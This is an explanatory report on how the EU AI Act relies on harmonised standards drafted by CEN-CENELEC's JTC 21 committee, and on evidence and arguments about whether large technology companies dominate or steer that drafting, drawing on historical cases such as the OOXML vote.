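# Industry influence over the technical standards for the EU AI Act

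## What does the AI Act leave to technical standards?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, but most of its obligations concern high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. A company that develops and sells such a system, a "provider" in the Act's terms, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

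The Act states these duties, known in EU product law as essential requirements, in broad terms. It does not specify how accurate a system must be or which tests a provider should run. Those details are to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies supply many of the people who write them. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, argues that large technology companies use this position to weaken the law. How far they could do so depends on what the Act leaves open and on how a standard acquires legal force.

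### The New Approach and the New Legislative Framework

The division of labour between law and standards predates the AI Act by decades. Until the 1980s, European legislators tried to write technical specifications into law, product by product, and governments took years to agree on each one. In 1985 they adopted the "New Approach", under which legislation contains only essential requirements and European standards supply the technical detail. For instance, a law can require that toys not catch fire easily, while a standard describes the flame test and the permitted burning speed.

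The New Legislative Framework of 2008 kept the 1985 division and added common rules on the bodies that test products, the authorities that police the market, and the CE mark, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the framework to 1985, conflating the two reforms. Since 2012 a separate law, Regulation 1025/2012, has governed the Commission's dealings with the standards organisations.

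The AI Act adopts this whole system for a new purpose. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) observe in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that no earlier EU law had used harmonised standards and CE marking to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. Regulation 1025/2012 mentions health, safety and the environment among the things a technical specification may cover, but not rights.

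### From request to legal effect

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the Commission. Officials discuss a draft with the standards organisations and with outside groups, including four organisations that receive EU funding to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. Representatives of the member states' governments must approve the request. CEN and CENELEC may refuse it, but they usually accept, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg explain in *Standard Setting* (2022), even when they doubt that they can meet the deadline. For the AI Act the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, among them risk management, the quality of datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. (A separate Code of Practice covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and gives no presumption of conformity.)

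JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, appoint experts to its working groups. CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts, so an employer or other backer has to fund their work. Any expert in a group can propose or contest text, and a draft advances when the group reaches consensus. The four EU-funded stakeholder organisations can take part without first joining a national body. European Commission officials also attend, explain the Act and comment on drafts. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that these officials are observers who neither vote nor draft. Confidentiality rules keep the working drafts and discussions from the public.

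A complete draft then goes to public enquiry. According to the Commission, any stakeholder may comment at this stage, but only the national standards bodies vote. In each country, a mirror committee decides the national comments and vote. Companies, public authorities and civil society groups can join it, typically for a fee. The comments go back to the working group. If one country wants a clause tightened and another wants it loosened, the experts can look for a compromise, reject one of the requests and risk a "no" from that country later, or drop the disputed passage. Pouget and colleagues note that dropping it may leave a standard that no longer covers everything the Commission requested.

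The national standards bodies vote again on the revised text, and this formal vote decides whether the standard passes. A rejected text can go back for more drafting, and only minor edits are possible after approval. The Commission, the EU-funded organisations and individual companies have no vote, although companies can argue their case in the mirror committees. Some of the AI standards may skip this stage. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, a second-hand summary of a CEN and CENELEC announcement, describes exceptional measures that allow publication directly after a positive enquiry vote.

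CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, usually for sale, but it does not yet have any special status under the AI Act. The Commission first has to assess whether the standard fulfils the request and fits the Act. For AI, it has chosen to do this with its own staff instead of outside consultants. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard may cover only part of an article, and an annex to each cited standard will show which clauses correspond to which requirements.

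### Voluntary in law, hard to avoid in practice

Providers do not have to use harmonised standards. A company may interpret the Act itself, with help from lawyers and handbooks, and demonstrate compliance in its own way. It then has to explain why its methods satisfy each requirement, and it carries the risk that an authority will disagree. If it follows a cited standard instead, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

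Gornet and Maxwell conclude that manufacturers who want to stay competitive find it difficult, if not impossible, to do anything other than follow the standards. One of the cases they cite is *Fra.bo*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2012. An Italian maker of copper pipe fittings had lost its certificate from a private German body. German law allowed other ways of proving that the fittings were sound, but nearly all German buyers wanted certified ones. The standard was German and the Commission had not cited it, so the case is only an analogy, but it shows how a voluntary standard can keep manufacturers who don't follow it out of a market.

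The AI Act's standards carry more weight because, in most cases, providers themselves assess whether their high-risk systems conform to the Act before selling them. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Among these, only biometric systems currently call for an outside assessor, as recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act, makes clear. Even for biometric systems, Article 43 lets most providers assess themselves if they have applied the cited standards in full. Providers of hiring software assess themselves whether or not they use a standard. When a provider checks its own system against a standard, nobody outside the company has to review the assessment before the sale, and a loosely worded standard makes the assessment easy.

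### What is an "acceptable" risk?

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, shows how much may be left to a standard. Providers must identify the hazards of their systems and take measures against them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes that judgment. Article 8 adds only that providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

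Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. In tests, it shortlists 30 per cent of men and 22 per cent of equally qualified women (the figures are invented). The company rebalances its training data and adds a human check, reducing the gap from eight percentage points to three. Is the remaining gap acceptable?

A standard that answered this would have to specify whether the risk must be acceptable to the company, the employer who buys the software or the applicants who lose out. It would also need a way of measuring the gap, since comparing shortlisting rates can lead to a different conclusion from comparing error rates. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a standard could also cover who should be on the team that makes the judgement, when a provider should consult the people affected, and which hazards a competent practitioner ought to know, set out as a checklist. The experts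 in a JTC 21 working group would make these choices, subject to votes by the national standards bodies and the Commission's assessment. The European Parliament and the national governments, which passed the Act, do not vote on them.

A standard gives the company a task it can finish instead of an open question. The company carries out the steps, documents them and signs its own declaration of conformity. If an authority later thinks that three points is too much, it has to show that the system breaches Article 9 despite the presumption of conformity.

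Gornet and Maxwell object that this requires something standards cannot deliver. A laboratory can establish that a toy burns slowly enough, and the finding will hold for every toy of that model. But whether a difference in treatment violates someone's rights depends on the circumstances and, they argue, a judge must decide it. They would still use technical standards to spread good practice, but not to certify that a system respects fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on AI and society, has pointed out that the Act's wording is ambiguous, including the word "acceptable" in Article 9. Corporate Europe Observatory takes up the point and asks how much bias a system may have, and when a dataset is representative enough. It argues that these are the kind of value questions that societies normally leave to legislators and courts.

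The objection is sound, but the Act would not necessarily protect people better without standards, because each provider would then decide alone what is acceptable, without comments from anyone else. Courts also keep a role when a provider follows a cited standard. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements of the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law, and the CE mark does not settle that claim. The standard mainly makes it harder for regulators to enforce the Act itself, because they must now argue against a procedure or threshold that a private committee chose.

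Much depends on whether the committee prescribes a result or a process. A food safety limit on lead, set in parts per million, prescribes a result that any laboratory can check. A similar standard for the hiring software would set a maximum gap, for example two points. A process standard would require the company to measure the gap, try to reduce it, have qualified people consider what remains and record their reasons. Two companies could follow that process faithfully and both receive the presumption of conformity, even if one ended up with a gap of one point and the other with a gap of six.

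Pouget and colleagues expect the AI standards mostly to prescribe processes, because AI systems are too varied, and experience with them too short, to set reliable numerical limits. Sebastian Hallensleben, speaking to Corporate Europe Observatory as chair of JTC 21, said that standardising processes "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, warned in the same investigation that a company can meet every requirement while the harm persists. A numerical limit on bias would be easier to enforce, but it also has a drawback for people worried about rights, because the committee would be making a value judgement for the whole of Europe that a process standard leaves to each company.

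### The timetable

The Commission adopted its request, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 30 April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one, C(2025)3871, which refers to the Act as adopted and gave them until 31 August. They missed that deadline too, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

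The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in its recitals include the late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

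The postponement gives companies time to prepare, and it also exempts more systems from the high-risk rules. Under the amended Article 111, the rules do not apply to a system whose type and model was already on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Hiring software that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale, unaltered, without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Providers benefit from this whatever caused the delay, and the benefit alone is not evidence that any of them slowed the drafting.

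By late October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286 on quality management. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2025) gives 30 October 2025 as the start of its enquiry, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date its citation took effect. At that pace, any other standard would have to enter enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be cited before the December 2027 date. The rest were still under development in October, including the one on risk management, which would have to deal with the word "acceptable".

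## What does the history of standards bodies show about industry control?

In February 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan wrote in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* that industry had historically driven the standards process. They expected governments and the public to struggle to gain a meaningful role in it. They added that if industry-dominated bodies set weak standards, the regulation itself becomes weak.

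That last point is conditional, not a prediction. It comes from a short commentary comparing European and Chinese regulation for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The commentary gives standards only a few sentences, offers no historical cases and mentions neither JTC 21 nor the New Legislative Framework. It also says that regulators benefit from leaving detailed requirements to specialised bodies, provided those bodies can resist capture, where rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

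Corporate Europe Observatory set out a fuller historical argument in January 2025, drawing on *Engineering Rules*, a history of standard-setting by JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy. Engineers founded national standards bodies in the early twentieth century to give industry sound standards sooner than markets or governments would. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) followed after the Second World War. From the 1980s, groups of companies increasingly set standards among themselves, and standards spread from products to management and social questions such as environmental policy. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that standards bodies saw little need to involve civil society while they were solving engineering problems, and that industry has dominated them throughout. On this view, the AI Act hands questions about rights to organisations that companies already control.

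### Manufacturers and the rule of balance

The early record on industry control is mixed. *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, by Yates and Murphy, shows engineers already arguing about it in the 1890s. In 1898 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers debated who should sit on a committee on generators and motors. One professor wanted to keep manufacturers off it, arguing that they would favour their own firms. A consulting engineer replied that a committee on how to make apparatus, without anyone who made it, would be like *Hamlet* without Hamlet. The institute appointed two engineers from General Electric, two from power companies, which bought the equipment, and two professors, one of whom also owned a manufacturing company.

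Around 1900, an American committee on iron and steel added many steelmakers as members, and critics dismissed its draft as a "manufacturers' specification" that was too lenient. The chairman answered that he had added the steelmakers to help get the specification adopted, and that the other engineers had been too busy to come to meetings. The American Society for Testing Materials, which grew out of the same group, then ruled that producers could never outnumber buyers and independent experts combined. The American National Standards Institute still had a similar rule in 2010, when its requirements normally limited any single interest to a third of the members on safety standards and less than a majority on others.

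So the founders deliberately let industry in, but they saw its dominance as a danger and made rules to prevent it. The "consumers" in those rules, however, were mostly other businesses. Balancing steelmakers against railways gave passengers no say, and a committee on hiring software that balanced developers against employers would leave out job applicants. Yates and Murphy also concede that balance varies between countries in the international bodies, where national organisations choose the delegates. Many of the company consortia formed since the late 1980s have no rule on balance.

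### Who attended ISO's meetings?

Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study of ISO to show that large companies are even stronger at the global level. It reports that industry was the largest group, industry and consultants together made up half the participants, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) made up 3 per cent. The figures are accurate, but they cover only one committee.

That study is *Who Develops ISO Standards?*, which Morikawa and Morrison (2004) wrote for the Pacific Institute, a Californian research group. They examined all 188 active ISO committees, but only to see which countries took part. Western Europe supplied 48 per cent of the participating members on average, although it had 12 per cent of ISO's full national members. They examined individuals' affiliations in one committee, TC 207, which is responsible for the ISO 14000 standards on environmental management.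 They sorted 2,560 participants into groups, using the attendance lists of the committee's annual plenary meetings from 1997 to 2003 and leaving out one meeting for which they had no affiliations.

Industry supplied 32 per cent of the committee's participants, standards organisations 21 per cent, consultants and certification firms 18 per cent, government 10 per cent and research 9 per cent. Morikawa and Morrison write in their summary that, contrary to popular belief, industry did not dominate the committee, but in their closing discussion they call it "heavily influenced by the private sector". Whether industry dominated depends largely on how one counts the consultants and certifiers, who earned their living from the standards but were not their main users.

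Plenary attendance is also a rough measure of power, because working groups do the detailed drafting and the few people who write the text may have more influence than the many who attend the plenary. The study is more persuasive in showing that NGOs were underrepresented. They were the smallest identified group at every meeting, even though the committee had recognised the problem by 1998 and set up groups to address it.

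Reserving seats for groups outside industry did not ensure that they could take part. When ISO began work on corporate social responsibility, it invited a much wider range of organisations than usual to join an advisory group. The human rights representative lacked the staff and money to attend any meeting in person, and resigned in April 2004.

### The vote on Microsoft's document format

A dispute in 2007 and 2008 over Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of Microsoft's Office software, shows what companies can do to get the standard they want. Microsoft wanted ISO to approve the format. ISO's approval could help the company win government contracts, but ISO already had a standard for office documents, OpenDocument, which rivals such as IBM and Sun supported.

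Ecma International, an industry consortium, had already adopted OOXML and submitted it to a fast-track procedure. To be approved, it needed the support of at least two-thirds of the countries participating in the responsible committee, and no more than a quarter of all the countries voting could oppose it. Each country's standards body decided how to vote, usually after consulting a national committee.

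In Sweden that committee had discussed the format for six months, and observers expected it to vote no. More than 20 companies, many with close links to Microsoft, then joined in the days before the meeting of 27 August 2007 or at the door. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that the rules allowed this if each company paid a general membership fee (2,000 kronor for a small firm) and a further 15,000 kronor (about $2,000) to join the working group. The result was 25 in favour, 6 against and 3 abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). Among the 34 voters, the newcomers probably outnumbered those who had followed the discussion.

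It then emerged that a Microsoft employee had e-mailed partner companies, telling them that Microsoft expected them to join and vote yes, and offering marketing help and extra support in return. In *Open XML*, a Microsoft blog post, a manager replied that the message had gone to two partners, that the employee had withdrawn it within hours, and that it had not affected the vote. He added that IBM had also been calling companies to urge them to join and vote no, and that Google had joined late as well. A spokeswoman for the Swedish Standards Institute confirmed that both sides had joined "very late".

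The institute annulled the vote, and Sweden abstained. Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid* reports that the institute's official reason was that one participant had voted twice. The institute did not object to the late arrivals, whom its rules allowed.

Switzerland, like Sweden, had a rush of new members. Many Microsoft partners joined its committee shortly before the vote, according to EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007), which reports the complaints of a digital rights network. At the international level, 11 countries upgraded from observer to participant before the ballot, which gave their votes more weight, and nine of them voted to approve. *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML*, a blog post by a critic of the process, suggests that Microsoft had urged them to upgrade, but acknowledges that this is an inference from how they voted.

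The format still failed in September 2007, when only 53 per cent of participating countries voted for it (Galli, 2007, *Office Open XML Down but Not Out*). ISO then gave countries time to resolve their comments and reconsider. The Czech Republic, Denmark and Finland were among those that switched to yes, according to ABC News' *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML*. In April, ISO (2008) announced that, in the final count, 75 per cent of participating countries were in favour and 14 per cent of all votes were against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but none won enough support on the boards of ISO and its sister body, the IEC, and the boards cleared the standard for publication in August.

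Neither O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan nor Corporate Europe Observatory cites this dispute, but it is relevant to the AI Act because national committees with paying members also decide their countries' votes in CEN and CENELEC. It shows that a company can change a committee's majority in a few days without breaking the membership rules. But Microsoft faced rivals with money and a reason to fight. Companies that all have to comply with a standard on bias testing may disagree about its details and still share an interest in keeping compliance cheap. The OOXML case is therefore little evidence of how hard anyone would resist a standard that suited most of the industry.

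### ETSI and the voting reform

The EU has already acted on a similar worry about ETSI, its third standards organisation, which specialises in telecommunications and digital technology. Companies can join ETSI directly and vote there, unlike in CEN and CENELEC. In its February 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the organisations representing whole groups of stakeholders.

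The Commission then left ETSI out of its request for AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the EU "reportedly" believed American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI. This motive fits the Commission's earlier complaint, but the account is second-hand.

In December 2022, the EU responded to the concern about voting with a general rule, Regulation 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023. When the Commission requests a standard, only representatives of the national standards bodies may now decide whether to accept the request, which new projects to start for it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. Companies can still send experts to draft the text. The reform mainly affected ETSI, since CEN and CENELEC already worked this way.

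The rule prevents a multinational from casting its own vote on a requested standard, but still allows it to join several national committees and argue for its position in each. The Swedish companies in 2007 had no vote at ISO either, and only needed to change Sweden's vote.

### The case for private standards

Industry also has good reason to be present, because companies know how their products fail and have to put the standards into practice. Yates and Murphy describe how American engineers investigated a series of steamboat boiler explosions in the 1830s and published safety guidelines, which were voluntary until they became law in 1852. The British delegate to the founding meeting of the International Electrotechnical Commission in 1906 reported that standardisation had never succeeded without the manufacturers' cooperation.

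Yates and Murphy also think that the traditional procedure can lead people to look beyond their employers' interests. Members have to give technical reasons, and the committee has to answer every objection. One American committee on radio interference worked through 11 drafts between 1987 and 1991, responding to the comments on each. One proposal would have required small laboratories to check their test sites 20 times a year. A laboratory's representative, who had an obvious financial interest in opposing it, mentioned the cost but based his argument on the sites' calibration records, and he may have been right.

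*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the most direct argument for using private standards to govern AI. It compares standards bodies, which it does not claim are ideal, with real governments, which also have limited knowledge and face lobbying. A public agency would struggle to hire enough specialists when companies pay some new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. Private committees can draw on people who build the systems, and can revise a standard without a new law.

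Mueller and Yoo acknowledge the risk of capture. Companies can use their technical knowledge to steer a design in ways other participants don't notice, and they can afford full-time standards staff. A large firm may even want a stricter standard than the public needs if compliance would cost its smaller rivals more. Their main reply is that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application companies want different things, so no group easily controls the result. They add that a well-designed body can limit the risk by being open, supporting weaker participants and requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders. Without consensus within each group, they note, a body with 15 per cent civil society members could declare consensus over those members' objections, as long as nearly everyone else agreed and had tried to address their concerns.

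This defence fits voluntary standards better than those for the AI Act. Mueller and Yoo rely on rival bodies to offer competing standards and on governments to threaten regulation if the results are poor. The EU has already regulated through the Act, and a better standard from another organisation would not carry the presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC also count votes by country, so they do not need the consent of a separate civil society group. Companies' expertise is still a good reason to include them, but it does not settle how many seats they should have or who should make the final decision.

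Yates and Murphy are more cautious about recent practice than about the older bodies. They warn that weakening the rules on participation, deliberation and balance may make standards less valuable to the public in the long term. The Regulatory Review's *Private Standards and Public Governance* (2019), a review of their book, also presents private standards as a complement to regulation and does not assume they can replace it.

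### What would count as capture?

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines capture more strictly than usual, as regulation that an industry deliberately and repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter and Moss had public agencies in mind, but the definition also works for a standards committee whose text acquires legal force. Showing capture in this sense requires evidence about who took part, what they changed and whether the public ended up worse off.

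Membership lists and attendance counts show only who took part. The 2004 ISO study and Corporate Europe Observatory's count of company employees and consultants on JTC 21 are both evidence of this kind.

To trace influence on a standard's text, a researcher would want successive drafts, the comments on them and the names of the organisations that proposed each change. This is hard to do for the AI Act standards because working drafts are confidential. The OOXML case provides strong evidence that companies recruited voters, but recruiting people to vote on a finished format is different from changing its wording.

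Showing harm requires a comparison. In the OOXML case, that means showing that governments and other users fared worse with two document standards than they would have with one, which cannot be established from the voting record. Influence may also improve a standard, as it would have if the laboratory was right about the 20 checks a year.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. In the strong form, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new system. In the weak form, regulation still helps people, but less than it would without industry pressure. Suppose a draft standard for hiring software limited the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, and developers got the limit removed. To call that capture, a critic would need to show that the developers caused the removal and that the limit would have protected applicants better. Even then,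 the capture would be weak if the remaining text made companies measure a gap they would otherwise have ignored.

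## Who writes the AI Act's standards, and how can companies shape them?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of the people who draft the AI Act's standards, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory asked JTC 21's secretariat for a list of participants but got no reply, so it compiled its own from what people had posted online.

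### Counting the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory compiled a list of 143 people it identified as involved in JTC21. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved. It found a few more names in conference profiles and similar pages, and interviewed over ten people active in European AI standard-setting. Corporations employed 54 of the people on the list and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory does not say in its text where the other 29 worked.

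"Industry" in this count is much broader than "Big Tech", the investigation's main target. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon two and Google at least one. Those 15 people make up about a tenth of the total.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership, but sees no reason to assume self-reporting was biased. Self-reporting probably did favour consultants, who sell advice on standards and gain from advertising a place on the committee. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with 16 JTC 21 experts, quotes one who mentions advertising on LinkedIn as a benefit of the work. Another expert complained that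 some people publicise their involvement without actively taking part.

The figures for national mirror committees are more reliable, because a few national bodies publish their member lists. Industry made up more than half of the French committee, academics and researchers 18 per cent and civil society 4 per cent. The British committee, which takes part despite Brexit, had 89 members, of whom over half came from industry and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and branches of Philips outnumbered civil society organisations. These committees decide how their countries vote, so their make-up may matter more than that of JTC 21. Three countries are a small sample, but the Brussels think tank CEPS (2023) had also described national standards bodies as composed mostly of companies.

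### Was industry in the majority?

The European Commission has given two different answers about who writes the standards. In one, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* of 8 January 2025, officials accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. They had access to a list of more than 200 registered experts, but it gives each person's national standards body, not their employer, so their statement was an informed impression rather than a count.

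In February 2026, the European Commission replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The Commission said the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the questionnaire covered country, gender, past experience and the interest each expert represented. The Commission did not define "independents" or give the response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

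Both answers could be true if the questionnaire counted consultants as independents. Without its 24 consultants, the industry share in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample falls from 55 to 38 per cent. Consultants, academics and civil society would then make up 60 of the 143 people, and a majority would require at least 12 of the 29 people not accounted for to come from outside industry, for example from public authorities. This is an inference. Membership may instead have changed, or people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Gornet also found that many experts have more than one affiliation, so a university lecturer who consults for companies could truthfully choose either affiliation.

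Industry's share of the whole committee cannot be determined from the sample, because nobody outside knows who is missing from it. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 experts, including all 143 on the list, the 78 from companies and consultancies would be 39 per cent. If the 57 missing people all came from industry too, the share would be 67.5 per cent. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, an article from a civil society project on digital policy, refers to more than 300 experts in May 2025. ETUC put attendance at the same meeting at over 160, so the higher figure may describe the membership. With 300 experts, the possible range widens to between 26 and 78 per cent.

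Gornet had better data on one part of the committee, Working Group 4, which deals with foundational and societal aspects. As a registered member, Gornet could see the names of all 218 people registered there and looked up their employers. Almost a third worked for transnational companies, including the largest technology firms. The thesis also classifies three in four members as private, but that category includes consumer groups, standards bodies and private research institutes, so the figure doesn't measure industry's share.

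Registration is a poor guide to who writes the text. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about 15 people were active across all the working groups. An officer on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards.

### Several countries, one employer

Most of the evidence on what companies do inside the committee comes from the two sets of interviews, which are not fully independent of each other. Gornet's took place between April and October 2024, shortly before Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation. The pool of active experts is small, so some people probably spoke to both. Gornet also warns that interviewees of every kind used the interviews to promote their own positions.

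The most common allegation is that companies get experts appointed through several national bodies at once. If experts from France, Ireland and Sweden then object to a proposal, three countries appear to oppose it, even if all three experts work for the same firm. Since the groups work by consensus, that may be enough to block the text.

Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Microsoft appear on both the French and British lists, which confirms the first step. The evidence of coordination is testimony. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts defended comments by colleagues from the same company who represented a different country. An anonymous expert said that people from seven countries had raised their hands together and voiced similar opinions, and later turned out to have the same line manager. One of Gornet's interviewees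 recalled that seven people from different countries objected to a proposal within ten seconds, and that all of them worked for one team leader. These two stories are so similar that they may come from one witness, although others told Gornet they had seen similar behaviour.

None of these accounts includes minutes or e-mails showing that an employer gave instructions, and colleagues may agree without any. But one industry expert told Gornet, "When you are doing standardisation, you are doing lobbying." Other participants find it hard to object, because experts at plenary meetings need only display their name and country, and anyone who points out a shared employer risks breaching the code of conduct. One interviewee said that most working groups now ask experts to state their employer.

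### Consultants with undisclosed clients

Knowing someone's employer does not show whose interests they represent when the employer is a consultancy, because consultants do not have to declare publicly which client, if any, is paying for their time. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list. Anonymous sources told the group that large corporations hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Several of Gornet's interviewees described the same practice. One interviewee from industry said that Chinese companies used it more than American ones and paid far better.

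The lack of a disclosure rule is well established, but nobody in either study named a consultant and the client behind them. Consultants also have interests of their own. The owner of one small firm told Gornet that writing standards helped the firm win work advising large companies on compliance. Such a consultant may profit from a demanding standard because customers need more help with it. The 55 per cent figure includes all 24 consultants on the corporate side, which assumes that they want what corporations want.

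### Company policies as first drafts

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on a topic such as testing for bias can submit it. If the group builds on that policy, the company will find the finished standard easier to comply with, and everyone else will have to argue for any changes to the text.

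This account comes from one named participant and gives no example from a particular standard, but it is plausible, and small companies do something similar. The small-firm owner told Gornet that getting the firm's own definitions into a standard was "indirect business development", because customers would later find that its product did exactly what the document described. A company's first draft need not be weak, since a firm with strict internal tests could propose them.

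### Delegation heads and meeting hosts

At plenary meetings, each national delegation has a head who speaks for it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations, including Ireland's. Heads must present the position their national committee has agreed, but Gornet's interviewees explained that they have some discretion because debates often depart from the agenda and they then have to improvise. An anonymous JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a head can abstain in a way that prompts everyone else to object, or support a proposal half-heartedly.

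Companies have also hosted and sponsored the committee's meetings. In February 2024 the committee met in Microsoft's Dublin office, and that November Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin. The Commission confirmed the Dublin venue and said that the national body chooses where to meet and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. The hosting is among the best-documented parts of the case against the companies, but there is no evidence that it changed any standard.

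### Texts carried over from ISO and IEC

JTC 21 can also adopt standards from ISO and the IEC. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the two bodies' joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, has been writing AI standards since 2018, which gave it a three-year head start on JTC 21. The European Commission prefers international standards where they fit the Act, because companies can then follow the same rules in several markets.

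The route through ISO and IEC is the best documented. By June 2025, CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, eight of which came from ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's list. These documents cover background matters such as terminology and data, and the Commission has not cited them as standards under the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory examined a progress chart that JTC 21's chair published in autumn 2024 and found that more than a third of the standards under development closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Seven of those texts had a named editor, and six of these editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM.

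An editor gathers comments and steers a group towards consensus but cannot dictate the result. How much these editors shaped the wording is unknown. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews about international AI standards, found very little public data on who proposes or drafts such standards.

An academic told Gornet that the ISO and IEC standard on AI terminology, which Europe has adopted, defines "transparency" as applying only to a system's outputs, not to the system itself. The academic thought this suited companies that do not want to give outsiders access, and said European drafters cannot depart from the definition. The EU-funded stakeholder organisations have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings, so they may first see such a text when Europe is about to adopt it. By contrast, most active JTC 21 experts also work in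 SC 42, with one interviewee putting the share at about 80 per cent.

International standards are not adopted automatically. Some participants wanted to use one, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's rules on quality management, but the Commission found it unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote its own standard.

### Delay and vague wording

Gornet's interviewees described another tactic, which doesn't require a majority. An expert can spend three hours disputing one paragraph and raise it again at the next meeting, until the others give up. Several said large companies do this to postpone standards, and also file comments to remove important keywords or turn requirements into guidance. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources also suspected deliberate delay.

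Deliberate delay by companies is hard to prove, because the work is slow for other reasons too. The drafters had to interpret a new law, and many had never written a harmonised standard. One expert told Gornet that civil society groups also slow the work by making consensus harder to reach. But large companies can cope without a standard better than small ones, since they have the money to demonstrate compliance in another way.

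Vague wording also has support outside industry. Gornet heard industry experts argue that companies should set their own risk thresholds, and civil society experts argue that standards should require transparency instead of settling questions about rights. Either approach produces a process standard. Computer scientists, mostly academics, pressed for detailed technical requirements. One expert from a small firm also wanted specific instructions, which are easier to follow without a legal department. If the finished standards are vague, that alone will not show which group was responsible.

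### Who represents everyone else?

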